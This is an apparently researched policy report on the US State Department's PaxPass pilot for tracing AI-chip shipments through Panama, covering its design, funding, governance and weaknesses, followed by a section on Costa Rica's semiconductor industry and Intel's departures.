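A better time to inspect the cargo closely is when the warehouse crew has the pallet on the floor. The funding notice does not specify who should take the photographs. If the distributor takes them, it can photograph genuine servers and then pack something else in the crate. Even an accurate photograph is no longer reliable evidence of the contents once someone opens the crate again.

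### Earning a place in the Fast Lane

Goods that pass preclearance would become eligible for a registry of "known parties and trusted shippers", and participating customs authorities could then give them Fast Lane treatment.

The department's wording does not separate trust in goods from trust in companies. Preclearance tests goods, while known parties and shippers are companies. The notice has no rule for how many clean shipments a company needs to join the registry, which matters because a clean record is fairly easy to build. The distributor in Colón could send 40 legitimate pallets of network switches through the system, join the registry, and put the diverted servers on the 41st. The department wants "continuous monitoring" of trusted shippers, but to deter this tactic, the monitoring would have to include surprise inspections of companies that have never failed one.

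The operator could also have ties to companies on the registry. One applicant asked what would happen if the organisation running the platform, or one of its partners, also owned a shipping or warehousing business whose cargo the platform scored. The U.S. State Department replied that applicants must disclose such conflicts and that it would write any necessary safeguards into the award.

The benefit to an honest shipper depends on how many customs authorities take part. Colombia is not among the 21 priority countries and economies in the notice, so the pallet could have a Fast Lane in Panama and an ordinary queue in Cartagena. Costa Rica is on the list and El Salvador is not. Since the department told applicants that activities must stay within the listed countries, El Salvador has no part in the planned extension unless Washington changes the list. (Argentina and Chile, which also joined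 in June, are missing too, so the omission may simply mean that the list is old.)

The department also has not set a target for how much time a Fast Lane should save. The pallet spends nine days in Colón because the distributor is arranging the sale, and faster customs clearance would not shorten that stay. Shippers whose goods are waiting for an official would gain the most.

### What a signed log can and cannot prove

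For the remaining component, the department wants an "immutable, cryptographically signed event log" that records the shipment's movements and connects to the systems shippers already use.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, which are two very large, linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. Suppose a trucking company collects the container at Balboa. Its software writes an entry with the container number, the time and the condition of the seal. A *hash function* turns the entry into a short fingerprint, and the software combines that fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the entry. If somebody later changes the time from 14:20 to 15:20, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce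 a new signature that passes.

Signatures protect individual entries, but a dishonest operator might still delete one. Designers guard against this by chaining the entries together, so that each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If H is the hash function and Eₙ is the nth entry, then the fingerprint is

hₙ = H(Eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Altering the fourth entry changes h₄, which changes h₅ and every fingerprint after it. The operator could recalculate the whole chain, but the results would no longer match the fingerprints that customs, the carrier and the shipper had saved. "Tamper-evident" is therefore more accurate than the department's "immutable", because people can still tamper with the record but others can detect it. A blockchain is one way to build such a log, but the notice does not specify one, and an ordinary database with chained entries and several independent copies might work just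 as well.

These checks show that the holder of a particular key made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. If the packer in Taiwan signs for four servers but packs only three, the log will keep the false count, and every later handler will sign for the sealed crate in good faith, having no reason to open it. Someone with a stolen key, or a clerk who takes a bribe, can also create false entries that pass every check.

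A swapped box is even harder to detect. In the Colón warehouse, someone could move the identifying tag from one pallet to another. The tag's history would remain intact but would now be attached to the wrong goods. Seals help only if they are hard to copy and somebody inspects them. Smugglers who hide drugs in legitimate containers often cut the seal and fit a replica. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, reported that Panama seized more than 95 tonnes of cocaine in 2023 and linked a significant share to containerised cargo, so some people in the region already have experience breaking into containers.

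Biometric Update's *BigBear.ai deploys biometric cargo security system in Panama* describes a platform from BigBear.ai and International Shipping Compliance (ISC) that uses biometric checks to link a driver to a vehicle and a container. Cyprus Shipping News reports that it also links the security seal. Panama Transshipment Group, the country's largest logistics operator, has started using the platform. Such a system can detect an unauthorised driver or an unexplained change during the truck journey, but it can't detect that somebody loaded the wrong servers before the driver arrived.

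The log also stops too early to meet one of the notice's aims, which is to follow goods from the mine to their final use. The objective for the log covers only the stretch from a freight processing facility to the destination port, so the pallet's record would end at Cartagena. The Colombian customer could collect the servers, wait a month and sell them to a forbidden buyer, or keep them in Bogotá and rent them to that buyer over the internet. The log's entries would still be true, but they would not show the sale or the rental.

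### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. The department has published no accuracy figures for PaxPass, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose 10,000 shipments pass through the platform, 50 of them illicit, and the system catches 90% of the illicit shipments but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 legitimate ones. It would catch 45 illicit shipments, miss 5, and flag 199 legitimate ones. Officers would therefore receive 244 flags, of which 45, or about 18%, would be correct.

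By one standard this is an excellent result. Officers who opened 244 shipments at random would expect to find one illicit shipment, where the platform has led them to 45. But its performance is sensitive to how common smuggling is and how often the system raises a false alarm:

| Invented case, per 10,000 shipments | Illicit shipments | Legitimate shipments wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
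|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 50 | 2% | 244 | 18% |
| Smuggling is ten times rarer | 5 | 2% | about 204 | 2% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 50 | 0.2% | about 65 | 69% |

The system catches 90% of illicit shipments in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but customs could not tell from it whether a flagged crate was worth opening.

Checking flagged shipments also takes staff time. If two officers spend four hours on each of the 244 shipments, the total is 1,952 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That seems manageable for 10,000 valuable shipments, but not if Panama extended the same checks to all its containers. For an honest shipper, the cost of a delay depends on the sailing schedule. At 8% interest, tying up the $1.2 million pallet for two days costs only about $530. The cost could be much higher if the pallet misses the weekly ship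 to Cartagena and the Colombian customer has engineers waiting.

The officers will make mistakes too. After dozens of false alarms, they may be tempted to wave the next shipment through, especially if the software gives a score without a reason. If they recognised only 80% of the 45 real cases, they would stop 36 shipments, and 14 of the original 50 would get through.

Customs authorities would keep their legal responsibilities under the plan, but Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) found no complete public framework for human review, correction or appeals. The distributor in Colón would want to know why the system flagged its servers, who could overrule the score, and whether the flag would affect how the system treats its next shipment. A tamper-evident log complicates the last question because nobody should be able to delete a mistaken entry, so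 the designers need a way to attach a correction that later readers can't miss.

Language is another problem. The department wants the recipient to train Panamanian officials to use the tool independently, but told an applicant who asked about Spanish that it was not a requirement. Reviewers who can't easily read the explanation for a flag are more likely to defer to the score.

Measuring how well the system works will also be difficult. The department suggests that applicants track results such as the number of shipments screened, precleared and flagged, but a useless system could do well on all three. False alarms are easy to count because officers inspect the flagged goods, but misses are much harder. In the starting case, 5 illicit shipments remain among the 9,756 that the system did not flag, so inspectors would have to open almost 2,000 of them to expect to find one.

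A pilot is unlikely to do that. A cheaper test would be to send dummy shipments through the platform with deliberate faults, such as a false weight, a copied seal or a switched tag, and count how many it detects. The department requires a baseline assessment, a mid-term review and a final evaluation. Any of these could include such a test, but the department does not specifically ask for one.

### Connecting to the systems already in use

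One applicant asked whether the platform would be a single system or a set of layers from different vendors. The answer was a single system that would integrate the many tracking systems customs, port operators and shippers already have. Another applicant mentioned ISC's deployment and asked whether the U.S. State Department wanted to build on it or start afresh. The department replied that PaxPass would not be a standalone product and would have to work with the software of freight forwarders, port authorities, customs and the places where workers split and recombine cargo.

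That last category is the important one for Colón. While the pallet is at sea, the carrier tracks it by a container number and a bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the goods. Customs uses a declaration number, the warehouse puts its own label on the pallet, and the manufacturer identifies the servers by serial number. A person can see that these all refer to the same four servers, but software can match them only if somebody records the connections. If the warehouse fails to link the serial numbers to the container bound for Cartagena, the servers can no longer be traced, even if nobody has been dishonest.

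The department has no preferred technical standard for connecting to customs or the Panama Canal Authority. Applicants have to propose one and justify it. This flexibility is reasonable, since a rigid American specification might not suit Panama's systems, and it lets applicants reuse formats the industry already knows. But somebody must build and maintain a translator for each system that uses different formats, and later participants could become dependent on the winning applicant's choice.

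Aduanas' *Especificaciones Técnicas Mínimas para Escáneres de Rayos X* (2025) already requires scanners for individual parcels in Panama to send their images to customs in the UFF 2.0 format. A platform that couldn't read UFF would be of little use for courier shipments, which may well include loose AI processors. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) is financing a $75 million programme to modernise Panama's customs infrastructure, including systems for management and traceability, so PaxPass has to connect to a customs service that is changing its own systems.

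Others have proposed linking Panama's trade data before. Díaz Correa's *Panama Trade Logistics Integration Platform* described a single point of access through which traders, carriers, banks and insurers could deal with government agencies. Webb Fontaine, a customs-technology company, promoted a platform called Portcel for monitoring imports, re-exports and transshipment. PaxPass has a narrower purpose, but its developers would need much of the same data from many of the same organisations.

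American developers have some experience with the credentials. EnvZone's *Transmute Executes Phase 5 Contract with US DHS S&T* reports that Transmute had demonstrated its technology to US customs. Its product turns trade documents into digital credentials that a recipient can check without calling the issuer. An applicant could plausibly adopt something similar for certificates of origin or invoices, but would still have to persuade warehouses in Colón to issue the credentials.

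The department prefers a 24-month project and expects to choose the next countries about 12 months in, if Panama's phase succeeds. The recipient would therefore have only about a year to connect the systems, train the officials and collect enough evidence to judge the result.

### How it differs from trusted-trader schemes

For decades, customs authorities have given favourable treatment to companies they trust. The United States started its main scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), in November 2001. Companies join voluntarily and show that they meet security standards, and customs specialists visit them to check. In return, members can expect fewer inspections and priority when they are inspected. The World Customs Organization promoted a similar idea in 2005 under the name *authorised economic operator*, and Panama has a programme of that kind. Some governments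 also recognise one another's members, so a company trusted in one country gets some credit in another.

Trusted-trader schemes mostly examine a company's general practices, such as who can enter its warehouse, how it hires and how it stores its seals. PaxPass would add evidence about a particular shipment. For a pallet of servers, a trusted-trader inspector might find that the distributor's warehouse has good locks and cameras, and a photograph of the serial numbers could show that the right servers were there on Tuesday. It makes sense to combine the two kinds of check because a dishonest owner with a secure warehouse might satisfy the inspector, and a careless owner might lose the servers an hour after the photograph.

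The funding notice mentions neither CTPAT nor authorised economic operators. Unless the recipient connects the registry to those programmes, a company that has already passed customs vetting may have to be vetted again for PaxPass. Recognition by other countries would be more valuable, but it usually requires long negotiations between customs services, which software can't shorten by much.

In 2017, when CTPAT was more than 15 years old, the US Government Accountability Office found that the customs agency could not determine how far members were receiving the promised benefits because of problems with its data. To show that the Fast Lane is faster, PaxPass's operators need to record from the start how long similar shipments take to clear inside and outside the scheme.

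### The precedent of TradeLens

TradeLens, which the shipping line Maersk and the technology company IBM launched in 2018, is the closest well-known precedent for a shared shipping record. It used a blockchain with restricted membership to let carriers, ports, customs authorities and cargo owners share documents and records of events, such as a container's arrival at a terminal. Its promoters reported that in one early case it cut the transit time of packaging materials to an American factory by 40%. The people selling the product chose that example, but it showed how better information might speed up shipments.

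TradeLens also attracted several of Maersk's biggest competitors, including MSC and CMA CGM, and the participating lines together carried more than half of the world's container cargo. Even so, Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close it, and it went offline early the next year. Maersk said the platform worked but was not financially viable because it had not achieved full collaboration across the industry. Two bank-backed networks that used the same kind of technology for trade finance also failed. We.trade became insolvent in 2022 and Marco Polo in 2023.

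This record suggests that the cryptography will be among the easier parts of PaxPass. Getting rival companies to keep entering accurate data will be harder, because much of the benefit goes to others. A freight forwarder that records every serial number pays for the labour, while the customs officer and the final buyer get most of the reassurance.

PaxPass has two advantages over TradeLens. It covers a much smaller set of goods, and each crate is valuable enough to justify some extra work. It could also offer shorter waits at customs, which no shipping line can promise. If participating governments deliver this, companies will have a direct reason to supply the data. But the department wants the project to continue on money from outside the US government once the pilot ends, so PaxPass would eventually have to succeed commercially, which TradeLens failed to do. Some of Maersk's competitors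 hesitated to put their data into TradeLens because Maersk partly controlled it, and shippers in Panama may be just as wary if the operator of PaxPass, or one of its partners, competes with them for cargo.

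## Who pays for the Panama pilot, who controls it and where it stands

An American organisation will build and run PaxPass, and the State Department will choose it and pay it. In the full text of the funding notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Programming* (2026), the department is more cautious about money than Helberg was at the June summit. These are the main terms, including some that the department settled in its answers to applicants:

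| Term | What the department has set |
|---|---|
| Total money | About $50 million for Phase 1 and Phase 2 together, if funds are available |
| Awards | One to three, of about $1 million to $50 million each |
| Who can apply | US businesses, non-profit organisations and universities |
| Deadline for applications | 20 August 2026 |
| Planned start | 30 September 2026 |
| Length | 24 months, or 36 in exceptional cases |
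| Choice of Phase 2 countries | About 12 months in, if Phase 1 succeeds |
| After the pilot | Money from outside the US government |

The US State Department confirmed that small businesses could apply. Six of the applicants' questions were about this, because Grants.gov, the US government's grants website, listed only for-profit organisations "other than small businesses". US national laboratories can't lead a project but can join one as partners. Panamanian companies can also take part only as partners, and only with the department's approval.

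### Where the $50 million would come from

Helberg announced $50 million in June. By 12 August, in an announcement quoted by PYMNTS, the department said that, "Working with Congress", it "seeks to commit up to $50 million". It has also reserved the right to reject every application, so the notice does not commit it to spending anything.

The likely source is money that Congress has already provided. The department lists the funding as "FY 23/25/25 CHIPS/ITSI", meaning the international technology fund that the CHIPS Act created. The repeated 25 is probably a typing error for 24. So the pilot doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve the $250 million that the department wanted for the wider Pax Silica Fund. "Working with Congress" may refer only to the consultation that usually precedes spending on foreign aid. The pilot would use the equivalent of half a year's ITSI money, but the department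 has not said how much of the earlier instalments is left.

The U.S. State Department's Grants.gov listing is more puzzling because it shows expected project funding of $0, just above a maximum award of $50 million. Nobody appears to have explained the figure publicly. Bureaucracy Times thought it deserved clarification but did not treat it as evidence that the money was missing. The explanation is probably mundane. The department left the same field blank in the listing for the 7 August posting, which had a different layout, and the newer layout may display an empty field as zero.

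The $50 million covers both phases, so only part of it is for Panama. The department told applicants to budget a definite amount for Panama and a planning estimate for the countries that follow, but it did not fix the split. An applicant could have proposed $35 million for Panama and $15 million for the rest, or the reverse. Because the recipient must be American, a good part of Panama's share will probably pay for American staff and software. Panama would mostly receive a working system and trained officials rather than money.

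Recipients don't have to contribute any money. An applicant that offers at least $25,000, from any source, gets five extra points out of 100, and a larger contribution earns nothing more. That minimum is 0.05% of the cost of a $50 million project. This is an odd incentive for a platform that has to find other funding after two years. The department also awards ten points for sustainability, but an applicant can earn those with a good plan.

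The department expects to reimburse the recipient's costs and won't pay for running a project that makes a profit. The project may still earn income, for example from user fees or software licences. The rules are looser for commercial suppliers. If the recipient buys software from one at a fixed price, the department will check that the total is a fair market price but won't ask what the software cost to produce. A technology company might therefore do better as a supplier than as the lead recipient.

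User fees are the most obvious way to fund the platform after the pilot. If it cost $5 million a year to run and handled 10,000 shipments a year (both numbers are invented), the fee would have to be $500 per shipment. The owner of a $1.2 million pallet of servers might gladly pay that for a reliable Fast Lane, but somebody shipping $20,000 of network cables would not. If the owners of cheaper goods left, the fee for everyone else would have to rise.

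### Which countries can take part

The department has a list of 21 priority partners, and Panama and Costa Rica are the only two in Latin America. Europe and the Middle East account for nine: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Greece, Turkey, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore, Indonesia, India, Kazakhstan and Australia.

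The notice was posted several times, and the versions help to show whether El Salvador's absence was an oversight. The U.S. State Department first listed the project on 30 June under a different number, with its bureau for oceans, environment and science in charge and no documents attached. A day later it listed the project again under the present number, with its economic bureau in charge. The version posted by 1 August has the same main terms and the same 21 names as those of 7 and 14 August. The start date for the work may have changed. An applicant whose question was answered on 31 July gave it as 1 October, a day later than in all three versions.

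So the department reissued the notice at least twice in the weeks after El Salvador joined, updating the budget templates and the answers to applicants but not the list of partners. This looks more like an oversight than a decision. The text still refers to sixteen partners, although Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, and the list also omits Germany and the Netherlands.

Two of the department's answers seem to conflict on how much the list matters. Answer 3 said that Phase 2 would include other signatories and countries the department was targeting as potential partners. Answer 13, responding to a question about Nigeria, said that activities "are limited to countries and economies that are listed". The answers are consistent if only listed countries are eligible and answer 3 describes the kinds of country on the list. An applicant following both could safely propose Costa Rica, but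 proposing El Salvador would have risked rejection, even though its government had signed the Declaration.

Costa Rica's place on the list makes it eligible for Phase 2 but does not guarantee selection. Applicants had to propose and justify several Phase 2 countries, and the department will make the final choice with the recipient's help. Costa Rica has a decent case because it borders Panama and its chip plants ship the kind of goods the platform is supposed to track. But it is competing with 19 other countries for whatever is left after Panama's phase. The organisations that win Phase 1 will also carry out Phase 2, so there will be no second competition in which a Costa Rican partner could help a new applicant.

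### What a cooperative agreement lets Washington do

A US agency normally signs a procurement contract to buy something for its own use. To support a public purpose, it can give a grant and mostly leave the work to the recipient. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the project.

One applicant asked the department to justify using a cooperative agreement, arguing that an agency paying for a technology platform might really be buying one. The department replied that this was foreign assistance, from which Panama and other partners would get "shared benefits rather than solely a direct benefit to the U.S." By saying "solely", the department concedes that Washington expects some direct benefit too. Under US law, however, the test is the *principal* purpose, and the platform's main daily users would be Panama's customs and port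 officials, so the department's position is reasonable. The choice still affects losing applicants, because the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contract awards, does not normally review awards of cooperative agreements.

Substantial involvement means that the department must approve each stage of work before the next one begins. It also approves the people who carry out the work, every foreign participant and every organisation that receives part of the money. It has a say in public communications and will join the recipient in presenting the project to foreign governments. It can end the award if the project no longer serves its priorities.

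These powers could slow the work down. For example, the recipient might finish the document-matching software in the fifth month and want to hire a Panamanian firm to connect it to the scanners at Balboa. The department would have to approve the finished stage and then the firm. If each approval took a month, the recipient would lose two of the twelve months it has to show that the pilot works. The delay could be worth it, though, because close supervision might catch a bad supplier or a badly designed component before it reached a port.

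That control begins with the choice of recipient. A panel of US government specialists scores the applications, with outside experts if the department wants them. The most points, 25, go to the quality and feasibility of the idea. No criterion deals specifically with data protection, the accuracy of risk scores or the treatment of shippers whom the system flags by mistake, though a panel could consider them under broader headings. The scores are advisory. The under secretary for economic affairs, who promised PaxPass, makes the final decision on who builds it and can take foreign policy into account.

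The department says it keeps its rights to use "intangible property", which includes software, under a federal grant regulation. The recipient normally owns the work, but the US government gets a permanent, royalty-free right to use it for federal purposes and to authorise others to do so. Washington could therefore give the scoring software to a contractor working for US customs without paying the recipient again.

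The department has not described any equivalent right for Panama. Its plan to train officials in "independent use of the tool" would teach them to operate the software, but they would still need a licence to keep running it after the US money stopped. If Panama's customs authority waits until the twenty-third month to ask about the price, it will have little bargaining power because its officers will already depend on the system.

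### What is known of Panama's part

The Declaration does not commit Panama to any particular project, and neither government appears to have published a separate agreement on the pilot. According to PYMNTS, the department announced in August that the pilot would develop the platform with Panama's ports and customs bodies. The department plans to advise on "burden sharing by foreign partners", so it presumably expects Panama to contribute something, perhaps staff, premises or access to scanners.

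Panama is not a party to the cooperative agreement, which binds the department and the American recipient, so some kind of separate agreement will be necessary. If Panama's customs authority refused to open its database, the department could stop paying the recipient, but that would not produce the data. The customs authority also could not agree on behalf of all the ports, because private companies run the container terminals and keep their own records of what arrives and leaves.

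Applicants could not easily show that those companies were willing to help, because the department said it would not consider letters of interest from private companies in Panama and asked applicants not to solicit any. This spares the companies repeated requests for the same letter, but the department may pick a winner before it knows whether any warehouse operator in Colón will take part.

The Panamanian side already has something to build on. In July, Sánchez (2026) reported in *Alianza histórica en Colón* that the customs authority and the Colón Free Zone were modernising their systems after almost two decades of delay. The two bodies said their two years of joint work had improved customs controls and made trade easier, among other results. This is encouraging because the pilot needs them to cooperate, but the recipient will have to make its software work with their new systems.

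Training is the most definite benefit Panama can expect. La Prensa's 1 September story on Panama's role as host listed customs training, project financing and cybersecurity among its topics. But the department has not published a course, a number of places or a date, and it probably won't until there is a recipient to do the teaching.

#### Who would hold the data

The department has not said who would store the shipment records, in which country, or for how long. Its instructions for measuring the project's results require secure storage and compliance with its privacy guidelines, but they don't specify who may read a shipper's invoice.

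The invoice for the pallet of servers in Colón shows what the distributor charged and who the Colombian customer is, which a competitor could use to undercut the distributor's next sale. If the recipient keeps such records on servers in the United States, American courts and agencies may be able to demand them. If Panama's customs authority keeps them, the recipient needs continuing access to improve its models, and the two must agree on what happens to that access when the award ends.

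It is also unclear how much US officials would see. The department says the system's findings would go to customs, tax and port authorities "in participating economies", which could well include the United States. The recipient must send the department quarterly reports, but these could contain only totals, such as the number of shipments screened. The federal regulation that reserves rights over software also lets the government use data produced under an award. A risk score might count as such data, but an invoice that the shipper wrote for its own purposes probably wouldn't.

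The department uses the same kind of worry to justify the platform. It wants to offer an alternative to "strategic competitors' insecure national transportation and logistics platform", almost certainly meaning LOGINK, a logistics data system backed by the Chinese government. It argues that a government could use such a platform for economic coercion. Shippers in Panama have good reason to ask for protection against the same misuse by Washington, and a published rule on access would be an easy way to provide it.

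#### How a shipper could appeal

No appeals procedure has been published. If Panama's customs authority held a shipper's goods, the shipper could presumably challenge that decision under Panamanian law, as it can now.

Mistakes are harder to challenge when customs makes no formal decision. Suppose the software gives the Colón distributor a bad score because another company has a similar name. Officers inspect its next ten shipments and find nothing wrong. Each inspection is lawful, so there may be nothing to appeal, but the distributor has lost days on every order. Only the American recipient might be able to correct the score, and the distributor has no contract with it. The same problem arises if the distributor loses its place in the Fast Lane registry. The department could deal with both cases by requiring the recipient to give reasons and answer complaints within a fixed time, and it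 can still add that requirement to the award.

### The commercial system already in the corridor

An earlier private project has similar aims. According to Bureaucracy Times, the American company BigBear.ai and Panama's Narval Group announced a partnership in August 2025, ten months before Helberg announced PaxPass. They work through International Shipping Compliance (ISC), whose platform covers the "Dry Canal" (the roads, railway and warehouses that link Panama's two coasts). The platform runs biometric checks on drivers and uses AI to look for anomalies.

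Accounts differ on how far the pilot has progressed. According to Bureaucracy Times, BigBear.ai said in May 2026 that Panama Transshipment Group had agreed to deploy the platform, while the trade publication Biometric Update reported a deployment. One applicant for the State Department's money described ISC as "already running live". All of these accounts appear to originate with the company or people with an interest in the market, and none gives the number of containers checked or problems found. The safest conclusion is that a customer has adopted the system, but it may not cover much of the corridor's cargo.

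BigBear.ai has been expanding in the same field. Bureaucracy Times found in BigBear.ai's third-quarter filing that the company had bought some of the assets of CargoSeer, an Israeli customs-technology company, for about $5 million. In October, BigBear.ai announced more than $225 million in contract awards since July, some of it for work involving US customs. A lobbying firm disclosed $80,000 in income from BigBear.ai for the third quarter, but the disclosure doesn't mention Pax Silica or the State Department. All this would make BigBear.ai a plausible applicant, but there is no evidence that it or its partners applied or that the department promised them anything.

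An applicant already working in Panama would have had a legitimate advantage, because applicants score higher for experience and contacts in the country. The department also asked applicants to explain how they would avoid duplicating existing activities, which would have been harder for any rival of ISC. If BigBear.ai's group did apply, it would face a different problem, because its partner Panama Transshipment Group is in the cargo business and the system would be scoring that partner's shipments.

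The applicant who asked about such conflicts of interest had suggested remedies, including outside audits, barriers to sharing information and independent review of the operator's own cargo. The department left the remedies to the award, which is normal practice because the right safeguard depends on who wins. But shippers can't judge the safeguards until the department has chosen an operator, and perhaps not even then unless it publishes the terms.

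Other applicants asked about favouritism. One asked whether the department had given any company private guidance on what it wanted, which the department denied. Another asked whether it had an unstated preference for a particular cloud provider, logistics company or past collaborator, and whether it would disclose one by formal amendment. The department said it would judge applications "fairly and objectively" by the published criteria, but didn't say whether it would disclose a preference. A third asked how far back a reviewer's past work for an applicant would count as a conflict of interest. The department said federal ethics rules require reviewers to certify that they have no conflicts, but didn't specify a period.

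These questions show that some applicants were suspicious, which is common in a competition this size, but they are not evidence that it was rigged. The timetable is a better ground for complaint. The department announced the project to the press on 12 August, which was the last day for applicants' questions and eight days before the deadline. A company that had watched Grants.gov since the start of July had seven weeks to design a system for several countries and find partners, while one that learned of the project from the news had about a week. The department refused an applicant's request to extend the deadline to 8 September.

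### No known recipient by early December

The competition closed on 20 August. The planned start date of 30 September passed without any public sign of an award, and Bureaucracy Times could not verify a recipient when it checked on 17 November. The department had promised to notify unsuccessful applicants by 30 November. No winner appears to have come forward, and the department has not announced one.

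The department may have made an award without announcing it, since agencies don't issue a press release for every agreement and public spending records can lag behind the signature. It may also still be negotiating, because it can ask a preferred applicant to change its budget or plan before signing. Or it may have found no application good enough. Public information doesn't show which of these is the case.

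A late start would delay the rest of the schedule. If the department signed an award in mid-December 2026 and the work began at once, it would choose the Phase 2 countries around December 2027 and the 24 months would end in December 2028. Costa Rica would then wait another year to learn whether it had a place. The recipient may charge only for work done after the start date in the signed award, so until an award is signed, any company preparing the platform is doing so at its own expense.

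## What Costa Rica offers: chip assembly, skilled workers and business services

Of the three countries, Costa Rica has by far the longest record in the chip industry. For most of the time since 1998, its main contribution was assembling, testing and packaging chips, but Intel had moved that work to Asia by the time Costa Rica joined Pax Silica. The country still has chip design, electronic components and a large business-services industry. "Digital services", one of the roles Helberg named, therefore describes Costa Rica better in 2026 than it would have in 2024.

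### The chip industry stage by stage

The OECD's *Examining the domestic semiconductor ecosystem*, a chapter of a review much like the one of Panama, names the main firms:

| Stage | Main firms in Costa Rica | What they do there |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intel, HPE, Siemens, Altanova, Rydev, Grupo Capris | Design and check circuits, or supply design tools |
| Production equipment | Teradyne, Briskheat | Supply chip-testing machines and insulation |
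| Making chips on silicon wafers | None | |
| Assembly, test and packaging | Intel and Qorvo, which announced their exit in 2025 | Packaged and tested finished silicon |
| Components and circuit boards | Samtec, East West, Smiths Group, Zollner, Bourns Trimpot | Make the parts that surround a chip |

Intel's remaining engineers design parts of circuits and validate new chips, which means running many tests on early samples to find faults before mass production. Validation needs laboratories and experienced people but only a few chips, so it can stay in a country after the production lines leave.

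Costa Rica's chip industry is small. The OECD counted about 5,000 workers in 2022, and Intel's 2,800 direct employees were more than half of them. Intel also used 5,600 contractors, whom the total evidently leaves out. Intel's *Costa Rica Community Impact Report* (2024) listed 3,560 direct employees and about 4,200 contingent workers, a year before the company announced the closure. Costa Rica's medical-device makers employed 41,000 people in 2022, up from 11,000 in 2010.

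The chip industry looks even smaller in customs data. In 2025 Costa Rica exported $37 million of processors and controllers, $21 million of amplifiers and $34 million of other integrated circuits. Between 2023 and 2025 its chip imports exceeded its chip exports by an average of $122 million a year.

These figures are a poor guide to a country that packages chips for a foreign owner. If Intel sent silicon worth $200 to its Costa Rican plant and paid the subsidiary $15 to package and test it (both numbers are invented), statisticians would record a $15 export of services and leave out the $200, because Intel owned the silicon throughout. Naranjo (2025), in *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant*, put such exports at about $114 million a year before Intel reopened its plant and $750 million a year in the two years after it reinvested. Chip assembly was therefore recorded as one of Costa Rica's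 larger service exports, although it is hardly a digital service.

### Intel's two departures

Intel chose Costa Rica for an assembly and test plant in 1997 and began operating there the next year. By 2000, microchips made up 36% of the country's exports, according to The Tico Times' *Intel restarting assembly operations in Costa Rica, investing $350 million* (2020). The OECD puts Intel's contribution to GDP much lower, at an average of 0.61% from 1998 to 2015, with a peak of 0.9%. Most of the gap is probably due to imported silicon, which inflated the value of exports without adding much to local income.

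In 2014 Intel decided to move assembly and testing to Asia and laid off 1,500 workers. It built up research and development in Costa Rica, but the subsidiary's sales never came close to their old level:

| Sales of Intel Costa Rica, $ million | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assembly and test | 993 | – |
| Shared business services | 115 | 115 |
| Research and development | – | 89 |
| Total | 1,108 | 204 |

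After Intel's first departure, sales fell by more than four-fifths, but the services centre, which handles finance, procurement and similar work for the whole corporation, carried on almost exactly as before. This is the best available guide to the effect of Intel's second departure. The engineering and office jobs are likely to survive, but they will not replace the plant's sales.

Intel came back in 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted supply chains and many American companies wanted production closer to home. It planned to spend $350 million and raised that to $600 million in 2021. Naranjo, citing company reports, put Intel's total investment from 2020 to 2023 at about $1.5 billion.

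In July 2025 Intel announced that it would close the plant and consolidate the work in Malaysia and Vietnam. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Economic Blow as Intel, Pfizer, and Qorvo Announce Restructuring* (2025) quoted Intel's stated reason, "greater efficiency and utilization" across its factories. In other words, Intel had more packaging capacity than it could fill. Qorvo, an American maker of radio chips and the only other company packaging chips in Costa Rica, also decided to leave that year, after 29 years in the country.

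The lost work was quite advanced. *Intel announces departure from Costa Rica* (Q Costarica) reported that the plant handled chips made with several of Intel's manufacturing processes, including 18A, then its newest, and exported to 44 countries. On 5 May 2026, *Intel moves Costa Rica production to Vietnam* (Da, 2026) reported that the lines were now in Ho Chi Minh City, citing the management board of the city's high-tech park. The lines assemble, package and test high-end server chips for data centres. Costa Rica had therefore already lost its most direct role in the AI supply chain seven weeks before it joined Pax Silica, an initiative to secure that chain.

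The OECD treats 2025 as an atypical year in Costa Rica's trade data because relocating the lines meant shipping out the machinery, which raised exports of chip-making equipment.

There is no good evidence that assembly has returned since. Intel reversed its first departure after six years, so a second return is possible. But the company would need a reason to leave Vietnam, where its pledged investment has reached $4.115 billion. Washington has no obvious reason to press Intel to move, since the State Department lists both Vietnam and Costa Rica among the priority countries for PaxPass.

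The OECD suggested the same stage to Panama, whose government could learn from this history. A plant that is relatively cheap to build is also easier to move. Costa Rica lost the work twice, even though it had a trained workforce, a functioning plant and a friendly government.

### The partnership with Washington and the national plan

The US partnership began in July 2023, while Intel's plant was still expanding. A year later, PROCOMER (2024), Costa Rica's trade and investment promotion agency, told American chip companies that Washington had named the country "the first beneficiary" of the CHIPS Act. This overstated what was an exploratory partnership under the Act's small international fund.

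Costa Rica's government still built a national policy on the partnership. On 21 March 2024 it issued Decree 44409, declaring the semiconductor industry to be of public and national interest. It also launched the *Costa Rica Semiconductor Roadmap* (2024) by the Ministry of Foreign Trade (COMEX). COMEX coordinates the work of the other ministries, an arrangement the OECD welcomed as clearer than dividing the job among several bodies.

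The plan has four parts: improving education and training, including English; modernising tax incentives; looking for suitable investors and approaching them directly; and simplifying procedures such as health registrations and immigration. By 2025 COMEX had set up a working group that included chip companies and academics from 12 institutions. The OECD suggested adding labour and civil society representatives, who might raise questions about jobs and the environment that companies and officials would miss.

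Sixteen months after the launch, Intel, the country's largest chip company, announced that it was closing its plant. The closure shows the limits of a policy based on courting a few foreign firms, but it doesn't prove that the plan was bad, because Intel was responding to its own excess capacity.

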